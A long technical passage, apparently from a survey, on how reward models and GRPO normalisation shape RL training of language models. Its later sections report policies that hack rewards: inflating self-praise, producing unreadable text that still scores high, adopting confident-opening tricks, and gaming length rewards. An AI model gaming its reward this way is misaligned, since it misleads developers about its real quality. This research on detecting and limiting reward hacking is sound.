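The model trains on ordinary preference pairs. For each pair, it writes four critiques of the preferred response and four of the rejected one, each with a score. A critique of the preferred response earns +1 if its score exceeds the rejected response's average score by a set margin, and −1 otherwise. The rule is reversed for critiques of the rejected response. GRPO then makes the successful critiques more likely.

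Rewarding the size of the gap between the scores made training collapse. The model kept widening the gap after the scores were in the right order, until they moved to the extremes.

Song and colleagues trained three kinds of 32-billion-parameter reward model on the same 21,000 pairs and tested them on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in subjects such as maths and coding. The new scorer averaged 77.1%, almost the same as a pairwise judge (77.7%) and well above a Bradley-Terry scorer (71.6%). It beat the pairwise judge on JudgeBench but not on RM-Bench.

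They then used the scorer to train Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight rollouts. The scorer needed eight evaluations per prompt, compared with 32 for RRM, a pairwise model that compared each rollout with four others. The policy's accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than with RRM. Averaging four scores for each rollout raised accuracy to 56.6%, above the result with RM-R1, another pairwise model. The questions have known answers, so measuring accuracy doesn't rely on the model that supplied the rewards.

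With this scorer, X would have the same expected score in both of the groups above, and the average score could rise as the policy improved. The scores would still depend on which pairs were in the training data, and GRPO would still compare each response's score with the others in its group.

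## Normalising scores within a group or a batch

A pointwise scorer judges each response alone, but most training algorithms then rescale its score using the scores of other responses in the group or batch. This can turn a negligible difference between scores into a strong training signal.

### Different gaps, identical advantages

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 0.800, 0.801, 0.802 and 0.803, and four responses to another prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages: −1.16, −0.39, +0.39 and +1.16. (These figures use the version of the standard deviation that divides by G − 1, where G is the group size. Dividing by G, as in the examples above, gives ±1.34 and ±0.45 for both groups.)

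*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language models that make recommendations, states the general rule that the squares of the advantages add up to G − 1 unless every score in the group is equal. In a group of eight where seven responses tie and one scores slightly higher, the top response gets +2.47 and the others −0.35, the same advantages as if one answer were right and seven were wrong. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only when the deviation is about as small as the constant.

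The rule does harm when small gaps between scores are mostly error. Suppose the scores above are the true values and the scorer's random error has a standard deviation of 0.01. Error then makes up about 98% of the variance in the first group and about 0.15% in the second, yet GRPO trains on both groups at the same strength. The largest rounding shift that Pulipaka and colleagues measured between hardware batches, 0.0016, is also bigger than the gaps between neighbouring scores in the first group. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language model agents, proves a lower bound on the error in a GRPO update. For a fixed amount of noise, this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

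### "Illusory advantage" in image generation

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effect an "illusory advantage" and blame it for failures in training image generators. Images made from the same prompt tend to look alike, so pointwise reward models give them nearly equal scores. GRPO enlarges these small gaps, and the policy learns to exploit whatever trivial feature caused them.

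They trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward model, the scores kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores varied less within each group and it failed sooner, which fits the explanation, although the two reward models differ in other ways too.

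To address this, Wang and colleagues have a pairwise model compare all the images in a group, and they use each image's win rate as its reward. They also tested an intermediate version that computes the win rates from UnifiedReward's separate scores. The table shows how well the images matched their prompts on two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues built the first benchmark themselves, and it uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader.

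| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Most of the improvement came from the change of judge. Converting UnifiedReward's scores to win rates accounted for 0.70 of the 5.84-point gain on UniGenBench and 0.85 of the 3.25-point gain on GenEval. Wang and colleagues still regard relative comparison as the key to stability, because the converted scores greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. Their evidence for that reduction is a set of example images. Their automatic measures of image quality can't be used to check this, since the HPSv2-trained model scored higher than the original on all four despite its oversaturated images.

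Their mathematical account is also flawed. They write the policy update as 1/σ times a sum involving each score's distance from the group mean, where σ is the group's standard deviation, and conclude that the update grows as σ shrinks. But those distances shrink along with σ, so the two effects cancel. A group of nearly equal scores therefore produces updates about as large as any other group's, when they should be much smaller.

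### Rankings still force the scores apart

Replacing scores with ranks doesn't remove this problem. *RankBuffer*'s evenly spaced rewards for eight rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.70, so the top rollout always gets an advantage of 1/0.70 = 1.43, whether it is the one good answer among seven bad ones or all eight are paraphrases of one another.

Win rates from a consistent judge behave the same way because they are also evenly spaced. Wang and colleagues' method divides the win rates by their standard deviation, which cancels the wider spread they list as an advantage of win rates over clustered scores.

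Ranking limits outliers. Under ordinary GRPO, a single high score can have an advantage of 2.47, and that score could be faulty. But if eight responses are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve, the top one's advantage averages about 1.48 without ranking, so ranking hardly reduces it. Ranking can also add false differences. When one response is excellent and the other seven are equally poor, a complete ranking has to put one of the seven second, and that response gets +1.02 instead of −0.35.

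Comparing responses is more useful if it ranks responses of similar quality correctly more often than scoring them separately does. The pairwise model in *Pref-GRPO* may have done this, which would explain why it improved results much more than the converted scores did.

### Ties, repeated comparisons and dropped groups

If a judge declares all eight responses tied, every win rate is one half and every advantage is zero. A partial tie removes the false difference between the tied responses, but normalisation still gives the group the same overall spread, which then comes entirely from the remaining differences. When seven responses tie and the judge prefers the eighth by mistake, the eighth's advantage is 2.47, larger than the top response's advantage in a complete ranking.

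Averaging repeated comparisons makes the ranking more accurate when responses differ in quality, but it can't shrink the advantages of equally good responses if the win rates are divided by their standard deviation. Suppose a judge picks winners at random among eight equally good responses. With one comparison per pair, the win rates have a standard deviation of about 0.2. Averaging 16 independent comparisons per pair reduces this to about 0.05, but the division scales the remaining differences back up, so the advantages are as large as before. Developers have to leave out the division to benefit from the smaller spread.

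Developers can also drop a group. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, excludes groups whose rewards are all equal. A complete ranking never produces such a group, so a developer who uses ranks would need a different test. For example, they could score the responses several times and skip the group if the scores of different responses vary no more than repeated scores of the same response.

Dropping groups changes which prompts the policy learns from. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often prompts contributed to training when each had a group of eight answers scored right or wrong. Easy prompts contributed to an average of 5.26 steps per run and the hardest to 2.14, because all eight answers to a hard prompt were often wrong. Those groups don't show which answer is better, so little is lost by skipping them. With a noisy judge, a strict cut-off could also discard prompts whose responses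 have small but real differences.

### Subtracting the mean without dividing

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. They were concerned about maths questions with right-or-wrong rewards, where nearly all the answers to a very easy or very hard question get the same reward. The standard deviation is then small, so dividing by it gives that question extra weight.

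*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the weight for large groups. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, Dr. GRPO in effect maximises p, while GRPO maximises 2 arcsin(√p). The second gives a small improvement in p a weight of

1 / √(p(1 − p))

which is 2 when the policy is right half the time, 3.3 when it is right 10% of the time and 10 when it is right 1% of the time. Both objectives are highest when the policy always answers correctly, but they distribute the effort differently along the way.

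With right-or-wrong rewards, the distortion in small groups is modest. *Many Right Answers* calculates that in groups of eight containing both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is between 0.354 and 0.535, so no group gets more than 1.51 times the weight of another. With continuous scores, this ratio has no such limit, and in the opening example GRPO enlarges the first group's gaps 200 times as much as the second's.

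The table applies several rules to those two groups, treated as one training batch.

| Rule | Scores 0.800 to 0.803 | Scores 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract group mean, divide by group deviation (GRPO) | −1.16, −0.39, +0.39, +1.16 | −1.16, −0.39, +0.39, +1.16 |
| Convert to ranks, then GRPO | −1.16, −0.39, +0.39, +1.16 | −1.16, −0.39, +0.39, +1.16 |
| Subtract group mean only (Dr. GRPO) | −0.0015, −0.0005, +0.0005, +0.0015 | −0.3, −0.1, +0.1, +0.3 |
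| Subtract group mean, divide by batch deviation | −0.009, −0.003, +0.003, +0.009 | −1.77, −0.59, +0.59, +1.77 |
| Subtract batch mean, divide by batch deviation | +0.64, +0.64, +0.65, +0.65 | −1.93, −1.07, −0.22, +0.64 |

Dividing by the group's deviation can also change what the policy learns, not only how fast. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a language model to forecast events, using scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and two rollouts forecast 70% and 90%. The Brier score penalises the squared error, so the penalties are 0.09 and 0.01 if the event happens, and 0.49 and 0.81 if it doesn't. The honest forecast has the lower average penalty, 0.21 against 0.25. But in a group of two, dividing by the deviation discards the size of the difference and keeps only which forecast did better. The 90% forecast does better 70% of the time, so training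 favours it.

*AlphaBet* found this kind of overconfidence. Runs with and without the division picked the right outcome about equally often, but the division made the probabilities progressively worse, as measured by the Brier score and a second scoring rule.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found another such change when the rewards themselves depend on the other rollouts. With a bonus for diverse answers, the policy settles on a mix of two answers. Dividing by the deviation shifted that mix by up to 0.19, and the size of the shift rose and fell with group size. Policies trained from a 9-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01 of the predicted mix.

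The evidence on general chat quality is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) removed the division by the standard deviation when training with a Bradley-Terry-style reward model. Win rates on two chat benchmarks improved and the responses became more varied. Removing the division made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards, as one would expect if it mainly amplifies noise.

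In *RankBuffer*'s experiment with a pointwise judge, however, Dr. GRPO scored 56.15 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 72.73 for GRPO, and scored lower on the other three benchmarks. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each response's contribution to the loss by its length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Another possible explanation is that the judge's scores were close together but mostly in the right order, in which case enlarging the gaps would help.

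### Normalising each kind of reward separately

Developers often add several rewards together, such as one for a correct answer and one for following the required format. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that normalising the total can hide differences between groups. In a group of two rollouts scored on two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 if the totals are 0 and 1. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better rollout then satisfied both requirements instead of one.

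GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. In a group of two responses, total rewards of 0 and 1 give sums of ±0.71, while totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41. GDPO then normalises these sums across the batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Some training runs failed without this step.

If the first two of three rollouts satisfy only one requirement and the third satisfies only the other, their totals are equal. With equal weights, GDPO then gives every rollout an advantage of zero, as GRPO does, because the non-zero advantages for each reward cancel in the sum. Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can learn from rollouts like these, but it can do so only if the weights are unequal.

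In five training runs on a tool-calling task, GDPO reached higher rewards than GRPO for correctness and format. GRPO without the division improved correctness as much as GDPO but never learned the format reliably. On maths problems with a length limit, GDPO improved accuracy on the AIME competition by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another.

These tasks used rules to check the answers, so the rewards contained little noise. With noisy judges, normalising each reward separately could amplify the noise. Suppose a judge's scores for accuracy range from 0.2 to 0.8 and its scores for tone from 0.800 to 0.803. An ordinary sum would give tone almost no influence, but GDPO gives it as much as accuracy, even if the differences in tone are only noise.

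This may be why GDPO's results with LLM judges are inconsistent. It did much better than pointwise GRPO in the second pass of Yang and colleagues' tournament experiment, but in *RankBuffer* it scored 64.35 on AlpacaEval 2, more than 8 points below GRPO.

### When prompts share a batch

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch preserves the relative sizes of the gaps in different groups. *Many Right Answers* shows that each group then influences training in proportion to its share of the batch's reward variance. In the table, the group with scores from 0.2 to 0.8 has practically all of the influence. This is reasonable if the scorer uses the same scale on every prompt. If it uses a wider range for poems than for coding questions, the poems will dominate training.

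*REINFORCE++* (2025) argues for normalising scores across the batch because a group's mean and standard deviation are estimated from only a few rollouts, so each rollout's score affects them. In a batch of about 1,000 rollouts, the estimates are almost constant, and a rollout's own score barely affects the numbers used to normalise it. Developers can subtract each group's mean before normalising across the batch, or use only the batch mean and standard deviation.

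In the version that uses only batch statistics, advantages depend on the arbitrary zero point that Bradley-Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores. In the last row of the table, every response to the first prompt gets a positive advantage. Adding 5 to all four of that prompt's scores changes none of the preferences that the reward model predicts, but it lowers the advantage of the best response to the second prompt from +0.64 to −0.83, even though none of the second prompt's scores have changed. It also raises the batch's standard deviation from 0.23 to 2.84, which shrinks the gap between the advantages of the second prompt's best and worst responses from 2.57 to 0.21.

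A larger batch makes the batch mean more stable but doesn't remove these offsets. The offsets do less damage than the example suggests, because adding a constant to every advantage on a prompt doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all possible responses have to add up to 1, so training can't raise them all. But a single update uses only a few sampled responses, and on those the offset acts as noise. The shrunken gaps weaken the useful signal relative to that noise.

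Subtracting the group mean removes the offset. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt also removes it, because the rollout's score and the reference's score contain the same offset. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between these two scores is the log-odds that annotators prefer the rollout to the reference. Unlike a group mean, a fixed reference works with a single rollout per prompt. Its score also stays the same as the policy improves, so the average difference can rise during training and show progress. In GRPO, this subtraction changes nothing, because the reference score is the same for every rollout in the group and subtracting the group mean cancels it.

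The reference also introduces an offset. If it is excellent on one prompt and poor on another, rollouts of equal quality will look bad on the first and good on the second. Any error in the reference's score shifts the scores of all rollouts for that prompt by the same amount. Unlike the arbitrary zero, though, the new zero has a meaning, because it corresponds to a response that developers can inspect.

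### Scores that track prompts better than responses

Even when absolute scores are meaningful, much of their variation may come from the prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores for four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The correlation was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average score.

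Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The judge's scores reflected which prompts had received better answers overall, but that does not help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Picking the judge's top-scoring response achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

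GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the 74% of score variance that comes from differences between prompts. This was the most reliable part of the judge's scores. What remains has a correlation of only 0.27 with the reference scores, so they account for about 7% of its variance. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then scales up the remainder, including its errors. If developers used only the batch mean and standard deviation, about three quarters of the variance in the advantages would come from differences between prompts. The study measured selection with a fixed judge and did not train a policy, so these effects are inferred from the arithmetic and the study did not test them.

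The gap between the two correlations also appeared with five other judges on a smaller sample. GPT-5.2 had the highest correlations, 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and achieved 69% of the possible improvement. Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.31 and 0.23, and achieved 19%. Recalibrating the judges' scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but did not improve selection.

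Adding easy comparisons can hide the problem. When the researchers included a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, even though the model was no better at telling the original four responses apart. A developer who checks a reward model this way could easily overestimate how much a policy will learn from it.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

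Even when a reward model ranks responses perfectly, training can also be slow if their scores are nearly equal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for training that doesn't divide scores by their standard deviation. When reward variance, the variance of the scores of the policy's own responses to a prompt, is low, each update barely changes the policy. The minimum time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows with the inverse cube root of this variance, so a thousandfold reduction in variance makes that minimum about ten times as long.

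They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's responses and other models' responses. They also made a compressed copy of the true reward, which kept every ranking but reduced the gaps between scores. The table shows four of the seven rewards, all adjusted to a common overall scale.

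| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the learned models lost this advantage, and the true reward could start to fall as the policy exploited their errors.

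Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's responses had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and Razin and colleagues designed one of them to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

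The result seems to favour dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a reward model shrinks every gap on a prompt by the same factor, GRPO's advantages don't change, and the policy learns as fast as before. But accurate scores that are compressed and clustered scores that are mostly noise have the same small standard deviation, and GRPO enlarges both. The division also can't help when a reward model separates only responses that the policy almost never writes, because most groups then contain no useful difference to enlarge.

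Reward variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between policies. This is another possible explanation for Malik and colleagues' finding that some reward models with high benchmark scores hardly improved a policy from a different lineage. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

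## How optimisation exploits relative scores

Training makes a policy better at getting high scores, whether the scores reflect quality or error. Reward hacking usually means scoring well without doing the task well. Overoptimisation begins when further training raises the score while true quality stalls or falls. (Hong and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a reward model that stops improving on unfamiliar data.) Both problems also occur with pointwise scores, but scores that depend on other responses add some weaknesses and reduce others.

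### Choosing the luckiest response

Suppose several responses are equally good, and a scorer adds a random error to each one's score. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, the top score among 4 responses is on average 1.03 units above the mean, and the top score among 16 is 1.77 above, even though the top-scoring response is no better than the others.

Responses usually do differ in quality. If true quality also has a standard deviation of one unit, the top-scoring response of 16 scores 2.50 units above average but is only 1.25 units better. If the error is twice as large as the differences in quality, it scores 3.95 units above average but is only 0.79 units better. Averaging four independent scores for each response halves the error, which reduces the 1.77 in the first example to 0.88.

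Error of this kind wastes effort, but it doesn't make quality fall as the number of candidates grows, because a higher score is still some evidence of a better response. Quality falls when the largest errors favour bad responses. This may explain why Fan and colleagues' unpenalised reward model did worse than random selection when it had many candidates.

The effect of a scoring error on training also depends on whether the error recurs. A judge that samples its reasoning makes partly new errors each time, so a response scored too high in one training step may be scored too low in the next, and much of the error averages out. A trained reward model gives the same text essentially the same score every time. If it overrates answers that open with a compliment, every such answer benefits, and training makes compliments more common. Repeated scoring reduces the judge's sampling errors but does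 not correct a consistent bias like this one.

Ranking the responses within a group doesn't help either, since it forces even equally good responses apart.

### How much optimisation the data can support

The standard study of overoptimisation is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, so they could measure true reward exactly while optimising a learned proxy for it. They measured how far optimisation had gone by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the optimised policy from the starting one. True reward at first rose roughly with the square root of this divergence, then declined.

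For best-of-n selection, K is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. If true rewards follow a bell curve, no policy with a given K can improve on the average by more than √(2K) standard deviations. The limits are therefore 1.13 and 1.92, close to the 1.03 and 1.77 that selection with a perfect scorer would achieve. Selection with a random scorer whose scores also follow a bell curve would raise those scores by the same 1.03 and 1.77 standard deviations, but would not improve the true reward on average.

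Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data to this account. In their model, responses have independent true rewards with standard deviation s, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons, they prove that

largest possible gain = s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which an average of 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than find the best of the relevant ones. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger K risks optimising the proxy's errors.

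The data limit rises very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons between responses to 1,000 prompts. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes between them. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. Growth was still slow when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

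The experiment covers selecting responses from a fixed policy and reweighting them to imitate reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences for future work.

A proof for noisy labels gives some support for ranking responses by win rate, the share of comparisons each response wins when every pair in a set is compared. As the set grows, the response with the highest win rate becomes, on average, almost as good as the best one. But the proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with independent errors. If a judge favours confident writing in every comparison, its errors are not independent, and more comparisons will not average them out.

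Developers can also collect new preferences and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that this slows overoptimisation but that each round improves performance less than the one before.

### Traits that win comparisons

A response can win a comparison because of features that don't make it better. Tripathi and colleagues found that irrelevant changes of style flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of absolute scores. A policy trained on pairwise verdicts might therefore become wordier and more assertive than one trained on absolute scores.

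The training runs in *Writing-Zero* had the opposite result. The researchers used two methods to train Qwen3-32B-Base in creative writing. One used an ordinary pointwise reward model with GRPO, and the other used a pairwise judge that wrote out principles and a critique before scoring two responses. The researchers measured the average length of the responses and of the passages in which the policy praised its own work or explained how well it met the request.

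| Policy | Response length | Self-justification | WritingBench | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | not reported | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Pointwise reward | 1,872 | 417 | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise reward | 1,292 | 58 | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Supervised training only | 1,251 | 125 | 8.56 | 3.31 |

Self-justification took up more than a fifth of the average response after pointwise training and less than a twentieth after pairwise training. Some of the pointwise policy's responses degenerated into unreadable text, yet the policy got the highest score on WritingBench, a public benchmark. A separate reward model, which the researchers had trained on preferences for their own test prompts, gave this policy low scores that matched its poor quality. That model was also pointwise, so one pointwise scorer can detect exploitation of another if their weaknesses differ.

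The pairwise judge was less accurate than the pointwise model, so accuracy doesn't explain its advantage. On the researchers' two writing tests, it agreed with the recorded preferences 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the pointwise model. Besides the form of the reward, the runs differed in their learning algorithm. The pairwise run's algorithm gave rewards of only +1 or −1, so an extreme response couldn't get a higher reward than one that narrowly won. This cap alone may have prevented some of the hacking.

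The difference was smaller when both methods started from a model that had already undergone supervised training. Human evaluators preferred the pairwise-trained policy on 28 of 166 prompts and the pointwise-trained one on 18, and had no preference on the other 120. If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time.

Other studies also report that comparisons are harder to hack than pointwise rewards. Wang and colleagues found that pointwise rewards produced unnatural colours in generated images, which win rates largely avoided. In the research-writing experiments by Yang and colleagues, scores fell during the second pass through the data for both versions of pointwise GRPO, but rose for every relative method except one of the ten tournament settings. Of the four tournament settings they continued into a third pass, three improved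 and one fell from 55.0 to 54.5, leaving all four between 51.9 and 55.3.

Pointwise training sometimes deteriorated, but two versions of Dr. GRPO that used pointwise scores improved slightly in the second pass, from 35.95 to 37.38 and from 36.97 to 37.51. Each result comes from a single run, and the judge that supplied the rewards also graded the policies.

The evidence of harm is clearer when developers reward a trait directly by comparison. To make reasoning models more concise, some methods reward each rollout for being shorter than the others in its group. This reward has no target length, so a shorter rollout always earns more, however short the others already are. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that policies can hack this reward, and that accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, fell further than with other methods. Giving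 each question its own length budget reduced the hacking but could make training unstable.

More often, developers have to stop responses from growing. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), the visible answers grew rapidly without a length penalty, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. With the penalty, both grew moderately.

The effect of a length penalty also depends on how it is combined with the task reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that adding a length term to the task reward lowered task performance at every strength tested, while multiplying the task reward by a length factor did not. One possible reason is the way GRPO scales rewards within a group. If all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, an added length term is the only difference between their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation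 turns it into a full-strength signal to write shorter wrong answers. If the task reward is instead multiplied by a length factor and every wrong answer earns zero, all eight rewards stay at zero and the group has no effect.

### Flaws that the whole group shares

Any amount that every rollout in a group gains or loses disappears from the GRPO advantage. Let qᵢ be what rollout i would score without a shared feature, and let b be the effect of that feature on every score:

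advantage = [(qᵢ + b) − (mean of q + b)] / standard deviation of (q + b) = (qᵢ − mean of q) / standard deviation of q

Adding b to every rollout's score also adds b to the mean, so b cancels when the mean is subtracted, and the standard deviation doesn't change. This is true whether b is a bonus or a penalty. If all eight rollouts contain an invented citation and a reward model correctly deducts 5 points from each, the advantages are the same as if it had missed the invented citations.

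With a pairwise judge, the shared feature usually cancels earlier, because it helps or hurts both responses in each comparison equally.

A feature can still spread before its effect on relative scores cancels out. Suppose a judge overrates confident opening sentences, so that using one adds 1 to a response's log-odds of winning. The judge compares every pair among eight rollouts that are otherwise equally good. Their expected win rates depend on how many of them open confidently.

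| Rollouts using the trick | Win rate with the trick | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.50 | – |

The first rollout to use the trick wins 73% of its comparisons. Once all eight use it, each wins half, the same as when none did. But however many use it, a rollout with the trick has a win rate 26 percentage points higher than one without it, so a rollout that drops the trick scores much lower than the others. If readers dislike the trick, the policy has become worse, yet its average win rate is still one half and training penalises any return to the old style.

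The formulas imply that even a useful habit stops earning a relative advantage once every response has it, though this is a deduction and not an experimental finding. For example, Yang and colleagues give an extra point to every rollout in the required format. Once all eight rollouts being compared follow the format, the point no longer affects their relative scores, but breaking the format would still lower a rollout's score relative to the others.

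Pointwise scoring doesn't solve the problem by itself. The policy learns from differences between the responses it samples, so if it never writes a response without the flaw, no score can train it to leave the flaw out. If one rollout in eight avoids the flaw and the scorer penalises the flaw, that rollout gets a large advantage. The flaws most likely to last are therefore those that the scorer rewards or fails to penalise, and those that the policy never avoids.

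Developers can at least use a pointwise average to detect a flaw that the scorer penalises, because the average falls as the flaw becomes more common. If the scorer rewards the flaw, the average rises, as it did on WritingBench for the policy that had begun to write gibberish.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages a trick even when every rollout uses it, if the starting model rarely did. GRPO normally applies this penalty outside the advantage, so it doesn't cancel when rollouts are compared with each other. The penalty also discourages useful changes, because it depends only on how improbable a response was for the starting model.

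Another remedy is to change the judge's criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) observes that developers' initial lists of criteria describe good answers more fully than faults. In one example, an answer about testing for carbon dioxide gets 9 points if it mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers that mention it get the same points, even if one has a fault the list doesn't cover. The proposed method compares candidate responses during training and uses the differences to write new criteria.

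By the algebra above, a new criterion affects training only if some rollouts meet it and others don't. Developers may also miss a trick when they compare two current responses that both use it. They would be more likely to notice it if they compared a current response with one from an earlier policy.

### Beating a fixed reference

Comparing rollouts with a fixed reference response holds them to a standard that doesn't change as the policy changes. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a rollout beats a reference answer as the reward. It computes this probability with the two responses in both orders and averages the results.

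This reward levels off once the policy reliably wins. If P is the probability that the rollout beats the reference, a small improvement in the underlying score raises the reward in proportion to P × (1 − P). That product is 0.25 when the two are evenly matched, 0.09 when the rollout wins 90% of the time and 0.01 when it wins 99%. The same improvement raises the reward about 25 times as much when the two are evenly matched as when the rollout wins 99% of the time.

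Xu and colleagues regard this flattening as protection against reward hacking, because a policy gains little by pushing an already high score to an extreme. They report that their policy could move relatively far from its starting point without hacking the reward. However, the flattening also weakens the signal for real improvements. The reward flattens at low scores too, so if the reference is so good that the policy almost always loses, an improvement hardly changes the reward.

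The protection also depends on the learning algorithm. Xu and colleagues use PPO, in which small differences in reward can lead to small updates. GRPO would undo the flattening because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation.

A policy can also specialise in the reference's weaknesses. In the earlier example with three responses, 60% of annotators preferred A to B, but B beat C 90% of the time, while A beat C only 55% of the time. Training therefore favours B if C is the reference, even though most annotators prefer A to B, and favours A if the reference is A or B. The favoured response can't change with the reference when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the response with the highest score then has the best chance of winning against every reference.

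In Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the policy trained only against the starting model was the worst of the trained policies at beating that model, so there is no sign that it had specialised in beating it.

*Writing-Zero* avoids a fixed reference by picking one rollout at random from the current group and comparing the others with it. A rollout's advantage is +1 if it beats this reference and −1 otherwise. The paper considered using the best response from an earlier group, but rejected this on the grounds that the policy would soon surpass it. *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes that with a single reference from the group, the number of judge calls grows linearly with group size, whereas comparing every pair makes it grow quadratically.

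Choosing the reference at random from the group adds luck, because the same rollout gets +1 against a weak reference and −1 against a strong one. A very strong or very weak reference also gives nearly every rollout the same reward. *Writing-Zero* therefore discards any group of 16 in which at least 13 rewards are the same. If the judge ranked all 16 rollouts consistently, this rule would discard more than 40% of groups. *Writing-Zero* also raises the concern that the policy could overfit to the superficial features of an unusual reference, but doesn't test this separately.

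A reference taken from the current group is similar in quality to the other rollouts, but it also has any flaw that the whole group shares. Developers could track the policy against a fixed reference without the flaw. Scoring against that reference wouldn't correct the flaw under GRPO, because the flaw would raise or lower every rollout's score by about the same amount.

### Whether a policy gains by weakening its rivals

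Ordinary training gives the policy no incentive to write bad rivals, even if a response's reward rises when its rivals are worse. This follows from how the update works, and none of the experiments described here tests it directly.

Developers sample the rollouts in a group independently, so one rollout cannot change the text of another. The update also treats the advantages as fixed numbers and makes winning responses more likely and losing ones less likely. As a result, responses in later groups tend to be compared with stronger ones.

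The identity that fixes the average win rate at one half makes this more precise. Let y and y′ be two independent responses from the same policy. A small change to the policy affects the average probability that y beats y′ in two ways:

change in average win rate = effect of changing y + effect of changing y′ = g + (−g) = 0

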